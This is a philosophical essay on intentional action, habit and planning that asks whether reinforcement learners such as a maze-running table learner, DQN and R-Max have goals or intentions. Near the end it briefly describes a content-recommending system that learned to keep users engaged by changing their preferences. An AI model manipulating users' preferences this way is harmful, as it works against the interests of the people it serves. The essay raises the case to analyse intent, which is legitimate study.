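Even if a rat passes the test, it may not act for a reason in the way the cook does. Butterfill (2001) argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that some actions occur because they are in fact reasonable ways of achieving the agent's purpose, while others occur partly because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Suppose we start running because we see that the last bus is about to leave. We may be trying to reach it before it goes, or hoping the driver will see us and wait, and we may not know which. Our purpose is clear and there are good reasons to run, but we need not be aware of them as reasons. Butterfill thinks rats act this way too, because their lever-pressing depends on what they want in a way that simple association does not seem to explain, yet they show no sign of thinking about reasons.

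Butterfill argues that awareness of reasons can also make a difference, using the example of Tom, who is driving with Ayesha and wants to impress her. Tom overtakes recklessly even though he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Butterfill argues that this is purposive, but irrational because Tom goes against considerations that he himself recognises. An account based only on how such actions normally succeed would leave this out. The example is less convincing than the bus example, because Tom may simply enjoy overtaking, in which case he is pursuing a different purpose and may be doing it well.

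Butterfill's distinction also affects what it means for a belief to cause an action in the right way. Richard wants a subordinate's good opinion and shows her special favour because he believes she is rich, although he also thinks that favours do not impress rich people. His desire and belief cause the favour, but her wealth is not his reason for it. If causing an action in the right way means that the agent sees the belief as counting in favour of the action, rats probably do not act for reasons. If it means only that the belief and desire work together as they do when such actions normally succeed, rats may act for reasons. The driver is hard to place. If asked why she turned, she would immediately say that it was her way home, which Butterfill considers typical of acting for a reason, but her answer does not show that awareness of this reason helped cause the turn.

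### Is one belief already a plan?

A rat that presses a lever because it believes this brings food chooses what to do by predicting the result of its action. It may therefore already be making a one-step plan. If so, this view and the planning theorists' view both require an agent to plan, and they differ over how much.

The case for calling it planning is that such an agent can do some of what the planner in the maze does. Suppose that an agent stores only two beliefs, that going left brings cheese and that going right brings water. If it becomes so thirsty that water is worth 20 to it, and it knows this, it goes right on its next trip, but the table learner does not. Niv, Joel and Dayan, in *A normative perspective on motivation*, suggest that habits can direct an animal properly only in motivational states that it was in during training. In the maze, going right is now worth 0.9 × 20,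 or 18, but the table learner's entry for it is still 5.4, so a greedy learner keeps going left indefinitely.

But planning means working something out, not just remembering it. The agent with two beliefs can want water, recall what brings water, and go right, without comparing the two directions or putting any steps together. The difference can show in behaviour if someone swaps the cheese and the water, then carries each agent into both rooms to see what is there. If both agents want cheese, the planner combines what it has just seen with its knowledge of which way leads to which room, and now goes right. The agent with two beliefs has no belief about the rooms to combine with what it saw, so it goes left and finds water. It seems better to say that this agent has plan content of the simplest kind but does not plan.

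If one step counted as planning, intentional action would require planning even on Davidson's view, but the requirement would be so weak that the cook would meet it by adding sage. Any experiment that showed a rat had a goal would also show that it could plan. If one step does not count, an animal can act on its goals without being able to plan, and a psychologist who has found the goal must run another experiment, such as swapping the cheese and the water, to find out whether the animal can combine two beliefs.

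The answer makes no difference to the two original agents in the maze. If the numbers in a program can amount to a desire and a belief at all, the planner has both and goes left because of them. The table learner has no belief that going left brings cheese. Davidson allows that a person can do something for no reason besides wanting to do it, so one might reply that the learner simply wants to go left, and does so on purpose, though not for the cheese. But Davidson also held that a desire shows itself in more than the actions it explains, such as in feelings and other behaviour. The learner's 9 shows itself only in going left, so calling it a desire only repeats that the learner goes left.

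## The view that acting intentionally does not wait for a plan

Planning theorists and followers of Davidson both explain an action by the agent's state of mind, whether a settled plan or a belief and a desire. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that intelligent action cannot always depend on something the agent did beforehand. On the view he attacked, a chef recites the recipe to himself and then follows it, using his intelligence only in the reciting.

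### Ryle's regress

Ryle argued that intelligent action does not need planning beforehand. If it did, a chef could cook intelligently only after planning what to do. But planning is also something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly. Stupid planning would not make the cooking intelligent, so the chef would have to plan intelligently. That would require him to plan his planning first, and to plan that planning before it, without end, so he could never start cooking. Yet chefs do cook intelligently. A good chef shows his intelligence in the cooking itself, for example by tasting the sauce and turning down the heat.

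The same regress threatens intentional action if every intentional act must be planned and planning is itself an intentional act. A defender of planning could apply the requirement only to bodily action, but would have to explain why thinking is exempt. A more promising reply is that people do not always plan on purpose, since thoughts about what to do often just occur to them. Schlosser, in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, argues that part of deliberation must be automatic. When a person deliberates, she weighs reasons according to certain rules. If she also had to choose those reasons and rules consciously, she would need further reasons and rules for choosing them, and so on without end.

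The planner in the maze avoids the regress because it calculates what each direction is worth before it moves, but never decides to calculate. Ryle's argument therefore refutes the claim that an intelligent act of planning must come before every intelligent act, but not the claim that intentional action needs some process in the agent that works out consequences. Anyone who makes this second claim, however, has accepted that an unplanned process can be intelligent, and must explain why such a process could not guide the chef's hands directly.

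### Asking the agent why

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe offered a way to recognise intentional action without looking for anything that came before it. She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question does not apply if the agent answers, "I wasn't aware I was doing that", but it does if she answers, "For no particular reason", just as the question of how much money I have in my pocket still applies when the answer is "None".

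In another version of the pump example, the man wants the people in the house dead. If he is repeatedly asked why, starting with why he is moving his arm up and down, he can answer that he is pumping, then that he is pumping to fill the cistern, and then that he is filling it to poison them. Each answer describes what he is doing more widely, and each thing described is a means to the next. Anscombe thought it absurd to suppose that he must have gone through these steps in his mind. His answers reveal an order of means and ends that is in the action itself.

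On this approach, the driver turns intentionally if she can say, without having to work it out, that she is turning because she is going home. Anscombe can also explain the driver's mistake on the evening of the pharmacy. If a man has butter on his shopping list but comes home with margarine, he cannot correct the mistake by changing the list, because the mistake is in what he did. The driver's wrong turning is the same kind of mistake, because it does not fit what she set out to do. We can recognise this without finding a difference in what went on in her at the junction.

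Anscombe's approach also makes the distinction between acting and intending to act less sharp. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she saw no sharp difference between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to the question "Why are you doing B?" Someone asked why she is putting on her coat can say that she is going to the pharmacy or that she is on her way there. It is harder to treat an intention as part of an action when the action never begins, as with Davidson's man who intends to build a squirrel house but does nothing about it.

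The driver may also be a less clear case than she seems. Anscombe held that an agent knows what she is doing intentionally without observing it. If someone interrupts the driver's thoughts about tomorrow's meeting to ask "Why?" and she has to look out of the window before answering, she is learning something about her turning that she did not already know. A quick answer would be better evidence that she turned intentionally, although she might still be making sense of her movement afterwards.

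*The Priority of Intentional Action* gives a more recent argument, based on child development. It claims that children understand what it is to act intentionally before they understand what it is to intend something, and concludes that recognising intentions depends on recognising intentional actions. The argument assumes that neither concept changes radically as the child grows up and that the two are not independent. Even if it succeeds, it concerns only our concepts. Intentions might still cause intentional actions, just as infections cause coughs even though a child can recognise a cough long before she has any idea of infection.

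### An intention in the action

John Searle treated intention as a mental state but did not require it to precede the action. In *Intentionality* (1983), he distinguished a prior intention, which an agent forms before acting, from an intention in action, which is present while she acts. Someone who suddenly hits a man may truthfully say that he formed no intention beforehand and just hit him. He still hit the man intentionally, because an intention in action produced the movement of his arm.

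Searle gives the example of a man who forms the intention to drive to his office and, on the way, shifts from second gear to third. The man formed no prior intention to shift gears, but on Searle's account he shifts intentionally because he has an intention in action to do so. Unlike Bratman, who leaves open whether the basketball player intends to stop on his left foot, Searle can say that the driver intends the gear shift as he makes it.

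Felletti (2023), in *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, reports Ezio Di Nucci's objection that an intention simultaneous with an action cannot cause it. This is not convincing, because a cause can be simultaneous with its effect, as when a hand pressing on a door keeps it shut. Searle also holds that the intention causes the bodily movement, and that the action consists of both. A more serious difficulty is knowing when such an intention is present. If we infer it only from the fact that the driver turned on purpose, we cannot use it to decide whether she turned on purpose.

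### Guidance and the spider

Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1978 paper that what a person does differs from what merely happens to her in that she guides the movement while it takes place, whatever caused it. He imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he does nothing, but he is ready and able to step in. The car is therefore under his guidance. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, stresses that this kind of guidance is passive. If guiding were itself an action, Frankfurt's account of action would be circular.

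For Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when adjustments would compensate for forces that interfere with it. But that is not enough for action, since a person's pupils adjust to the light without her doing anything. To count as action, the behaviour must be guided by the person, and not just by some mechanism in her body.

Frankfurt did not think this required any sophisticated mental life. A spider walking along the ground is doing something, whereas if a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them, the movement merely happens to the spider. *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, a set of teaching slides, quotes his claim that this contrast and the contrast between human action and mere movement "are the same". If so, an account of the contrast cannot rely on faculties or concepts that do not apply to spiders.

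One objection is that spiders might have intentions. A companion lecture, *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, raises this possibility and cites research on spider cognition. If spiders do have intentions, Davidson's explanation of action by intentions or reasons could apply to them too. But the example would still work with a simpler animal, as long as we can tell its own movements from those that someone forces on it. One could also deny that the contrast between own and forced movements is the same for spiders and people, since each might be active in a different way.

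The spider shows only that an animal can act without intending to. Felletti notes that Frankfurt did not think guidance was enough to make an action intentional, because he also required that an intention cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes animals' purposeful behaviour as a low-level kind of active doing. Di Nucci goes further than Frankfurt and treats guidance as enough for intentional action.

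### Chess without time to think

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher of skilled coping who drew on the phenomenology of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought that experts absorbed in a task often act without representing a goal at all. A chess master with only seconds for each move sees the position and his hand goes to the right piece. Dreyfus also used the example of Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who became unable to make easy throws to first base when he had time to think, but could still make difficult ones when he had to hurry.

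Experiments on golfers also seem to support this view. Di Nucci (2013), in *Mindlessness*, reports that Sian Beilock and colleagues found that expert golfers performed better under time pressure, while novices performed worse. In a related study, experts did worse when told to concentrate on their swing than when they had to count tones from a recorder, whereas novices did better when they could concentrate.

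John McDowell replied that Dreyfus wrongly pictured reason as detached from action. A person can use her concepts in the action itself. If we ask the chess master why he made his move, the question interrupts his absorption, but he can answer it because he already knew what he was doing. McDowell thought that Knoblauch's trouble began when he attended to the movements of his throw, and that knowing he was throwing to first base had never harmed him.

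Dreyfus answered that a chess master may be able to say only that the position demanded the move, and that any further reasons he gives may be a reconstruction. Even if this is true of the details, the master still knows that he is playing chess and trying to win, and the golfers counting tones presumably knew that they were trying to get the ball into the hole. The golfers' results are evidence against monitoring one's own movements, which McDowell never required. Neither philosopher thinks the expert needs to plan the move beforehand.

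But skill and habit are different, so an argument for one may not support the other. Felletti points out that Ryle contrasted them. Ryle thought that people acquire habits by drill and exercise them without paying attention to what they are doing, whereas a skilled person acts with care and watches for mistakes. The chef who adjusts his sauce shows intelligence in Ryle's sense, but the driver who turns while thinking about a meeting may not.

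### The case for habits

Bill Pollard argues that habitual actions are intentional, starting from the control people have over them. A person acting out of habit can step in at any time and do something else. The driver can brake when a child runs into the road, or go straight on if she notices a sign for the pharmacy. This control distinguishes her turning from a reflex, but it is not enough to make the turning her action, since a factory worker can also switch off a machine without the machine's movements being his actions. Pollard therefore adds, as Felletti explains, that a habit is part of who the agent is, so a description of the driver that omitted her habits would be incomplete.

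Pollard also thinks that habitual actions are intentional because they have goals, such as getting home. But digestion has a goal too, and it isn't intentional. Felletti suggests that habits differ from digestion in their history, because the driver set herself the goal of getting home when she first learned the route.

Schlosser makes this history part of his definition. He was responding to psychologists who hold that most human behaviour is automatic. One estimate puts the consciously controlled share at about 5 per cent. If only consciously controlled actions were intentional, people would do very little on purpose. Philosophers commonly answer that an intention can guide an action without being conscious, provided the agent could become aware of it. Schlosser thinks this is not enough. He argues that Davidson's cook can add sage intentionally without thinking about it, partly because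 we assume she has often added it before, at least sometimes with a conscious intention.

On Schlosser's account, an action is intentional if a conscious intention starts and guides it. A habitual action can also be intentional, and he calls such actions "derivatively intentional". The agent must either have formed the habit by doing such things with a conscious intention, or have picked it up in some other way and later endorsed it by consciously forming the intention. In both cases, the agent must still be able to become aware of the intention, and it must be true that they would still endorse it.

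In one of his examples, a driver takes the same right turn on her way to work every morning. He thinks she turns intentionally whether or not she notices the junction. He even allows that the junction might trigger the turn directly, without her representing any goal at that moment. The turn would then be intentional because of how she acquired the habit.

Schlosser reaches the opposite verdict when that history is missing. Suppose a man has absorbed from his surroundings an association between a group of people and rudeness. When he meets a member of the group, the association gives him the goal of being rude, and he pursues it in ways that suit the occasion without being aware of it. Schlosser says the man's behaviour is goal-directed but not intentional. He acknowledges that several attempts to repeat experiments on such unconscious influences failed or found smaller effects, but the case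 can test a definition even if it is rare.

The definition also seems to be right that the driver's wrong turning on the evening of the pharmacy was not intentional. If we stopped her at the junction, she would not endorse an intention to turn there tonight. But the test has to be what she would endorse on that occasion, because if she only had to endorse her general practice of driving home that way, the wrong turning would count as intentional too.

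### The case against

Felletti uses slips to argue that habitual actions do not need intentions to cause them. In one example, Evelyn decides on a Sunday morning to take bus 54 to a park outside the city, but she boards bus 32 out of habit, as she does on any working day to get to work. She did not intend to board it, so people can perform at least some habitual actions without intending them.

A defender of causal theories might reply that Evelyn had two intentions, one to take each bus, and that habit produced the second. Neil Roughley argues that a situation can trigger an intention in this way. For example, a person may form an intention to get up when her alarm rings, without deciding to, and her thoughts would reveal this intention if someone tried to stop her. Felletti answers that these thoughts may arise only because the interruption makes the person consider what to do. She adds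 that being committed to two incompatible plans would make Evelyn irrational, whereas Evelyn seems only to be distracted.

Santiago Amaya instead holds that a person who slips acts with an intention but fails to act as she would prefer. This fits someone who means to stop at the supermarket but drives straight home, because she did intend to go home. It fits Evelyn less well, because bus 32 would serve none of her intentions.

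Felletti's argument does not show that the driver lacks an intention when she turns on an ordinary evening. Habit may move her in the same way as on the evening of the slip, but on the ordinary evening she also intends to get home and is ready to correct herself if the road does not lead there. She might not need to intervene at the junction, just as Frankfurt's driver might not need to while coasting downhill. If readiness to intervene is enough for guidance, her intention can still guide the turn. The slip shows that such guidance sometimes fails, as it would if the coasting driver fell asleep.

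Felletti concludes that habitual actions are controlled but "non-intentional", meaning neither intentional nor unintentional. She takes the category from Chan, who argued in 1995 that such actions still come with an experience of acting. For example, if someone removes the browser icon just as Irene is about to check her email out of habit, she will be surprised and look for another way to open the browser. Felletti attributes this experience to the agent's control over the habit and over starting and adjusting the action. An advantage of her view is that causal theories can still be right about intentional action. Its disadvantage is that it puts a driver's ordinary turn and her slip in the same category, even though the driver meant to make only the ordinary turn.

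Di Nucci also holds that automatic actions fit causal theories badly, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that mindless behaviour is mostly "fully intentional and fully rational", and that it is a mistake to explain intentional action by the particular beliefs, desires or intentions that cause it, as causal theories do. He cites cases such as Davidson's unnerved climber. In his view, we hesitate to say that the climber let go intentionally, because the climber had no control over his hand. If control is necessary for intentional action, a theory based only on an action's causes is incomplete.

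Di Nucci proposes that an action is intentional under a description if the agent guides it under that description. The woman who turns on the light guides her hand, but she does not guide her action under the description "alerting a burglar", because she cannot reasonably be expected to know that a burglar is there. Felletti reports Asma's objection that this counts too many actions as intentional. If there have been many burglaries nearby, the woman can reasonably be expected to find out whether someone is prowling outside, but she still does not alert him on purpose. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) also criticises existing versions of the theory and recommends Anscombe's approach. Asma's objection is a good one, since what the woman ought to have found out bears on whether we should blame her, not on what she was trying to do. Requiring her actually to know what she is doing would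 help, but would bring back a mental state that Di Nucci hoped to do without.

### A plan with one part

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser gave the planners' reply in 1994. In the full analysis that Di Nucci quotes, a person acts intentionally only if a plan contained in one of her intentions suitably guides her. The action must also come about roughly as her evidence suggests it will, or through a reliable skill. Her way of carrying out the plan must be reliable, and its reliability must depend on her control over whether she succeeds. Mele and Moser meant these conditions to exclude lucky successes and cases such as the climber's.

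For simple actions, the plan can be as trivial as Mele's one-element plan for pushing a window closed. Someone who catches an unexpected ball, the case Bratman left unresolved, would also need only a representation of catching it. A follower of Mele and Moser can therefore say that the driver has a plan for the turn even if she never planned it.

This answers Ryle, because no act of planning has to come first. But it also gives up most of what people usually mean when they say that intentional action requires a plan. The agent need not have worked anything out or compared alternatives, and the plan may appear only when the action begins. Searle could accept nearly all of this, since what he calls an intention in action also represents the movement it produces. The remaining dispute is with Dreyfus, who denies that absorbed experts need even this minimal kind of plan.

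If plans can be this small, agents may too easily count as having them. The table learner outputs "left" whenever it goes left, and one might call that output a representation of going left. Mele and Moser can keep their requirement from becoming empty by insisting that a plan must guide the action, so that the agent can fall short of the plan and correct itself. The learner's output starts a movement, but the learner does not then compare the movement with the output.

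### An agent that has only habits

Many of the reasons for counting the driver's habit as intentional depend on her having abilities beyond habit. She can intervene because she can notice things and reconsider, and she can say why she turned because she understands what she is doing. On Schlosser's account, she must also have had a conscious intention at some time. The table learner with its learning switched off has none of this. It cannot refrain from going left, and even if a programmer gave it the words "to get the cheese", those words would not affect its movement.

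Anscombe did not require every agent to be able to answer "Why?" She ascribed intentions to animals, though she thought that a cat stalking a bird does not express its intention. We can see what the cat is after because its movements fit together as means to catching the bird. The learner's movements may fit together in the same way, at least from the outside. But if the cat stopped caring about birds, an observer would describe its movements differently, whereas the learner would keep making the same movements for worthless cheese.

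Frankfurt's notion of guidance applies more easily. Suppose three squares in a row lead to the cheese room, and training has given the learner a stored value for each step. Stepping forward has a higher value than stepping back, as it did for the model-based learner in the row of five rooms. If something pushes the learner back from the last square to the middle one, it steps forward again without any new learning, and it would do the same after every push. Its movement therefore compensates for interference, as Frankfurt requires of purposive behaviour.

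It is less clear whether this guidance belongs to the learner. A person's pupils can adjust without her guiding them because she is more than the mechanism that adjusts them. The learner is hardly more than its table, so nothing else in it could guide its movements or fail to guide them. One could conclude either that the guidance is the learner's own or that the learner is not yet an agent that could have any. Even on the first reading, Frankfurt would say only that the learner acts with a purpose, not that it acts intentionally, because no intention causes its movements.

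## The view that purpose comes from feedback, function or training

The learner steps forward again after every push because training gave the forward step a higher value than the step back. Several theorists hold that purpose consists in facts like this, about how a behaviour corrects itself or came about. If they are right, we can attribute a purpose to the learner without first finding a plan or belief in it. Some claim only that such a system has a purpose, others that it is also an agent, and a few that it can intend what it does.

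### Torpedoes, clocks and cats

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. He and Bigelow then joined Arturo Rosenblueth of Harvard Medical School in classifying behaviour without looking inside the thing that behaves. Their 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, counts any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour and divides behaviour four times. In the table, each row after the first divides only the "yes" cases of the row above.

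| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does the thing supply the energy? | Active: a running cat | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Is the behaviour directed at a final condition? | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Do signals from the goal correct it on the way? | Feedback: the torpedo again | No feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Does it anticipate where the goal will be? | Predictive: a cat heading for where the mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

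A clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its movement has no final condition to reach. A target-seeking torpedo does behave purposefully, because the gap between its course and its target controls its steering, and the steering closes the gap. If such a machine corrects too strongly, it overshoots, turns back too far and swings more and more widely. Rosenblueth and his colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

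Prediction enters only at the last division, and it comes in degrees. The cat predicts one path, while a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both target and stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues suspected that humans differ from other mammals partly in how many paths they can combine. Prediction makes purposive behaviour more effective but is not necessary for it, since the amoeba behaves purposefully without predicting anything.

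The table learner does not fit the scheme neatly. It uses a kind of feedback to recover after a push, but it receives no signal from the cheese. If someone takes the cheese away, the learner still walks to the empty room, much as the snake completes its strike after the frog has moved.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the whole scheme was too broad. Even a motionless object "behaves" on this definition if other things move around it. The definition of a goal is a more serious problem. A goal is defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite "correlation" with another object or event, and Taylor took "correlation" to mean little more than a relationship. Almost any process ends with things standing in some relationship, so almost any outcome could be the goal. He suspected that we identify a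 machine's goal only by tacitly bringing in human purposes. Taylor himself explained purpose by desire and belief, in a loose sense of both words. For example, a man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

Replying to Taylor's objections to the 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* what important difference it would make to the analysis of a car chasing a man to run him down if a mechanism were steering instead of a person. Feedback narrows the car's goal more than Taylor allowed. The chase also wears down the tyres, but the car turns after the man if he dodges, whereas nothing corrects it if the tyres wear too slowly. Some doubt about the goal remains, because a mechanism that tracks the man's body heat would steer in the same way as one that tracks his shape. To decide between them,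 one might ask how the mechanism came to steer as it does.

### Doing something because of its effects

In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed a formula that brings in this history. A system S does B for the sake of G if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

The second condition excludes tyre wear, because the fact that chasing wears tyres down does not explain why the car chases the man. The condition does not specify how an effect must explain the behaviour. The planner in the maze goes left because it predicts cheese there, while the table learner goes left because its earlier trips to the left ended in cheese, which produced the entry of 9. Both agents satisfy both conditions, so on Wright's formula both go left for the sake of the cheese. If a memory fault had written 9 and 5.4 into a new agent's table, that agent would also reach the cheese every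 time, but it would not be going left for the sake of the cheese.

The formula becomes harder to apply once learning has stopped. If someone empties the cheese room for good, going left no longer brings about cheese, and the first condition seems to fail. Going left would then have stopped being for the sake of cheese on the day the room was emptied, although nothing in the learner had changed. We can avoid this by taking "tends" to refer to the circumstances in which the behaviour developed. This reading also works for people, since a woman who looks in a drawer for her keys is trying to find them even if her husband has moved them, although unlike the learner she will stop looking there when he tells her.

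Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, cites Christopher Boorse's counterexample to Wright's closely related theory of function. A leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Poisoning people explains why the leak persists, but it is not the leak's function. An effect must therefore explain a behaviour through the right kind of process to count as its purpose. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in accepting natural selection and learning from feedback as such processes, because both build up complex traits that reliably bring about results.

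### How learning gives a state its job

Fred Dretske used learning to explain how a thought can cause behaviour because of what it is about. His example, as Butlin presents it, is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Some state of the bird's visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of this correlation. If the state had correlated with gravel instead, pecking would not have produced food, and the bird would not have learned to peck in response to the state. Learning has given the state the function of indicating red pellets, and for Dretske, being in that state amounts to believing that there are red pellets ahead.

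Dretske's account gives a reactive agent a kind of belief without any planning, but not yet a goal. The pigeon kept pecking at a signal although pecking cancelled its food. It had a state that correlated with the signal, and it learned to peck when in that state, partly because the state tracked the signal. So it seems to meet Dretske's three conditions, though it was not pecking to get food.

Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and could not come from evolution or design. Dretske wanted to exclude thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Requiring learning does this, but it would be better to have an independent reason for the requirement. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that an agent must have control, which means that the mechanism behind its behaviour must be its own, and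 that it makes the mechanism its own by learning. Räz illustrates this with a simulated game in which an attacker shows an arrow before each move left or right, and a defender has to block the attacker by moving the same way. At first the defender does not connect the arrows with the moves. The designers decide how it learns, but what it learns about the arrows depends on the games it plays, so control gradually passes from the designers to the defender.

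This is the opposite of Pollock's view that a rational agent need not learn. It shows that the designers lose some control, but it is less clear that the defender gains it. An attacker who started using the arrows the other way round could retrain the defender, and one might then say that the attacker had gained control. Räz claims only a thin kind of agency for the model, which represents no reasons or intentions.

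### An image classifier and a game player

Butlin thinks that learning of Dretske's kind is not enough for agency, because AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, would then count as an agent. In training, AlexNet assigns a probability to each category for a given image. It then receives the correct label and adjusts its connections to make that label more likely next time. Eventually some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and it came to cause that output because of the correlation. This satisfies Dretske's conditions, yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything.

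Butlin compares AlexNet, which was trained by supervised learning, with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games at a human level using a version of Q-learning. DQN receives the screen image and the score but, unlike AlexNet, is never given the correct answer. Its outputs also affect its next inputs, so a move that scores nothing immediately may make later points possible.

Suppose the maze's starting point also has a crumb worth 3, and eating it ends the trip. An agent that had learned only which action brings the most immediate reward would eat the crumb. The table learner compares 3 with 9 and goes left, because its updates have passed credit for the cheese back to the step that leads there. On Butlin's view, the table learner is an agent because it has learned to produce an output for its instrumental value. Such learning must be sensitive to how the system's outputs affect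 what comes next, and must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. The pigeon's pecking probably fails this requirement, since it did not become established by bringing food.

Some consequences of this view would surprise a planning theorist. A program that searches for the best route through a model supplied by its programmer is not an agent, because it has not learned anything. A table learner whose learning has stopped is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. A network trained by supervised learning to copy all the table learner's moves is not an agent, even if it never makes a different move. It was trained to match each move as the correct answer, and the rewards that followed the moves shaped only the table learner.

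Another consequence, which is harder to accept, concerns "multi-armed bandit" problems. In these, a system repeatedly chooses between options that give rewards at different rates, and its choices affect only the reward it gets. Butlin holds that systems built for these problems are not generally agents, because they don't need to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs. If going left delivered the cheese immediately, with no room to enter first, the maze would be a problem of this kind. It seems odd that removing a room could take away a learner's agency, when the learner would still go left because going left had brought it cheese.

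Butlin distinguishes having a goal from having a function. A heart has a function, and so may a connection in AlexNet, but only a whole system that interacts with its environment has a goal. He also says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. The table learner can therefore have a goal in his sense and still fail Heyes and Dickinson's test.

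In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward through a model of the environment are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". R-Max, an algorithm he describes in the earlier paper, searches forward in this way. It learns one table of where each action leads and another of the reward to expect in each situation. Before acting, it works through the possible sequences of actions for a fixed number of steps ahead and begins the most rewarding one. R-Max therefore uses the fact that left leads to cheese when it chooses, whereas in the table learner that fact only explains how a number got into the table. This still falls short of Butterfill's stronger kind of purposive action, in which the agent takes something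 to count in favour of what it does.

### Intent without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, make the bolder claim that model-free learners can have intent. They liken a trained model-free agent to "System 1", a popular name for fast, intuitive thinking, because the agent only looks up what to do. They accept that psychologists dispute the distinction between System 1 and the slow, effortful thinking of "System 2", and that it lends no scientific support to any algorithm. They also draw on Schlosser's point that habitual actions can be intentional, although his account requires a history of conscious intentions, which the table learner lacks.

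Ashton and Franklin's main argument uses a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. A person acts with the intention of bringing about X if she wants X, believes that her act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin observe that this definition does not explicitly require planning, and they look for each element in a model-free learner. The learner could be said to desire X if its reward function, the rule that assigns rewards, favours X over other outcomes. If an act made X more likely during training, the learner became more likely to choose that act. When it now chooses the act because of that experience, it arguably believes that the act might bring about X and acts because of that belief.

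They also question whether this stretches "belief" too far. Without a model, the learner cannot predict what its act will cause, so it does not know whether X is possible from where it is. In the maze, the learner also has a single entry for both its desire for cheese and its belief about where to find it, although the two should be able to change independently. An entry of 9 can come from cheese that is worth 10 and always there (0.9 × 10), or from cheese that is worth 20 and there half the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 20). The table therefore cannot distinguish a strong desire and a weak belief from a weak desire and a strong belief.

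Another definition does not mention belief. In 2021 Tadeg Quillien and Tamsin German tested an account of how ordinary people use the concept of intention, with good results according to Ashton and Franklin. On this account, an agent intended X if their attitude towards X caused X. Ashton and Franklin think the ordinary concept matters for the law because juries consist of ordinary people. But in this brief form, the definition implies that Davidson's climber intended to be rid of the other man's weight, since his wish to be rid of it caused his grip to loosen. The definition also requires the agent to have an attitude. Ashton and Franklin say that reinforcement learners have aims because they necessarily have a reward function, which repeats the first step of the argument from Duff.

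They also cite Peter Wallis, who argued in *Intention without representation* (2004) for a belief-desire-intention design that stores no symbols. He started from Rodney Brooks's robots, whose behaviour is a direct function of their surroundings, and concluded that intelligence in such a system belongs to the agent and its environment together.

### A test of disappointment

Duff also proposed a test of failure, in which an agent intends an effect if, when she acts, she would regard her action as a failure without it. If the driver reaches the pharmacy and finds it shut, her detour has failed, but it has not failed if her tyres show no wear. Ashton and Franklin suggest a version for model-free learners that have a value function, which gives the reward they can expect from each situation. In their version, we would ask what would disappoint the learner.

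They do not work this out, but a negative prediction error is an obvious candidate for disappointment in Q-learning. If someone has emptied the cheese room, the learner tries to eat and gets nothing, so the error is 0 − 10, or −10. On the face of it, the trip has failed by the learner's own standard. That standard was already in the table when the learner set out, so it also fits Duff's requirement that we look at the action as the agent saw it at the time.

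However, the error measures only reward. If someone replaces the cheese with a biscuit that is also worth 10, there is no error, so the test cannot show that the learner was after cheese in particular. The error can also reflect rewards that were not the learner's purpose. Suppose the step to the left crosses a warm patch of floor that gives a reward of 1, which brings the value of going left to 10. One day the patch is cold, and the error is 0 + 9 − 10, or −1. The learner is disappointed in this sense, but it would have gone left for the cheese anyway, since 9 is more than 5.4. Duff would hardly say that the cold floor made the trip a failure.

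A learner that has stopped learning is a bigger problem for the disappointment test. It only looks up the highest entry in its table, so it computes no prediction error, however often it reaches the empty room. An observer with access to the table could see that each trip yields less than 9, but then the observer would be making the comparison. The test therefore works least well for the agents Ashton and Franklin mainly discuss, whose policy stays fixed once learning has finished.

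Ashton and Franklin conclude, more cautiously, that we can perhaps call model-free learners intentional only when we consider them together with their training environment. They argue that because intent is a mental state of the actor, we should judge it by whatever the actor used to form its strategy, which for a model-free learner was its training. Someone outside the agent may then have to work out what it intends. For example, a system that recommends content might have learned to keep users engaged by changing their preferences. If changing them was a necessary means of doing so, then to be consistent we must say that the system also intended the change. The system could not do this causal analysis itself, but Ashton and Franklin find it unsatisfactory to conclude that intent is absent.

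Looking at what a system's training rewarded may well be the best way to find out what the system is aimed at. This view works less well as an account of where the intention is, because the training environment is not part of the agent and may no longer exist when the agent acts. In the same way, a thief's upbringing can help to explain what he wants, even though he is the one who intends to steal.

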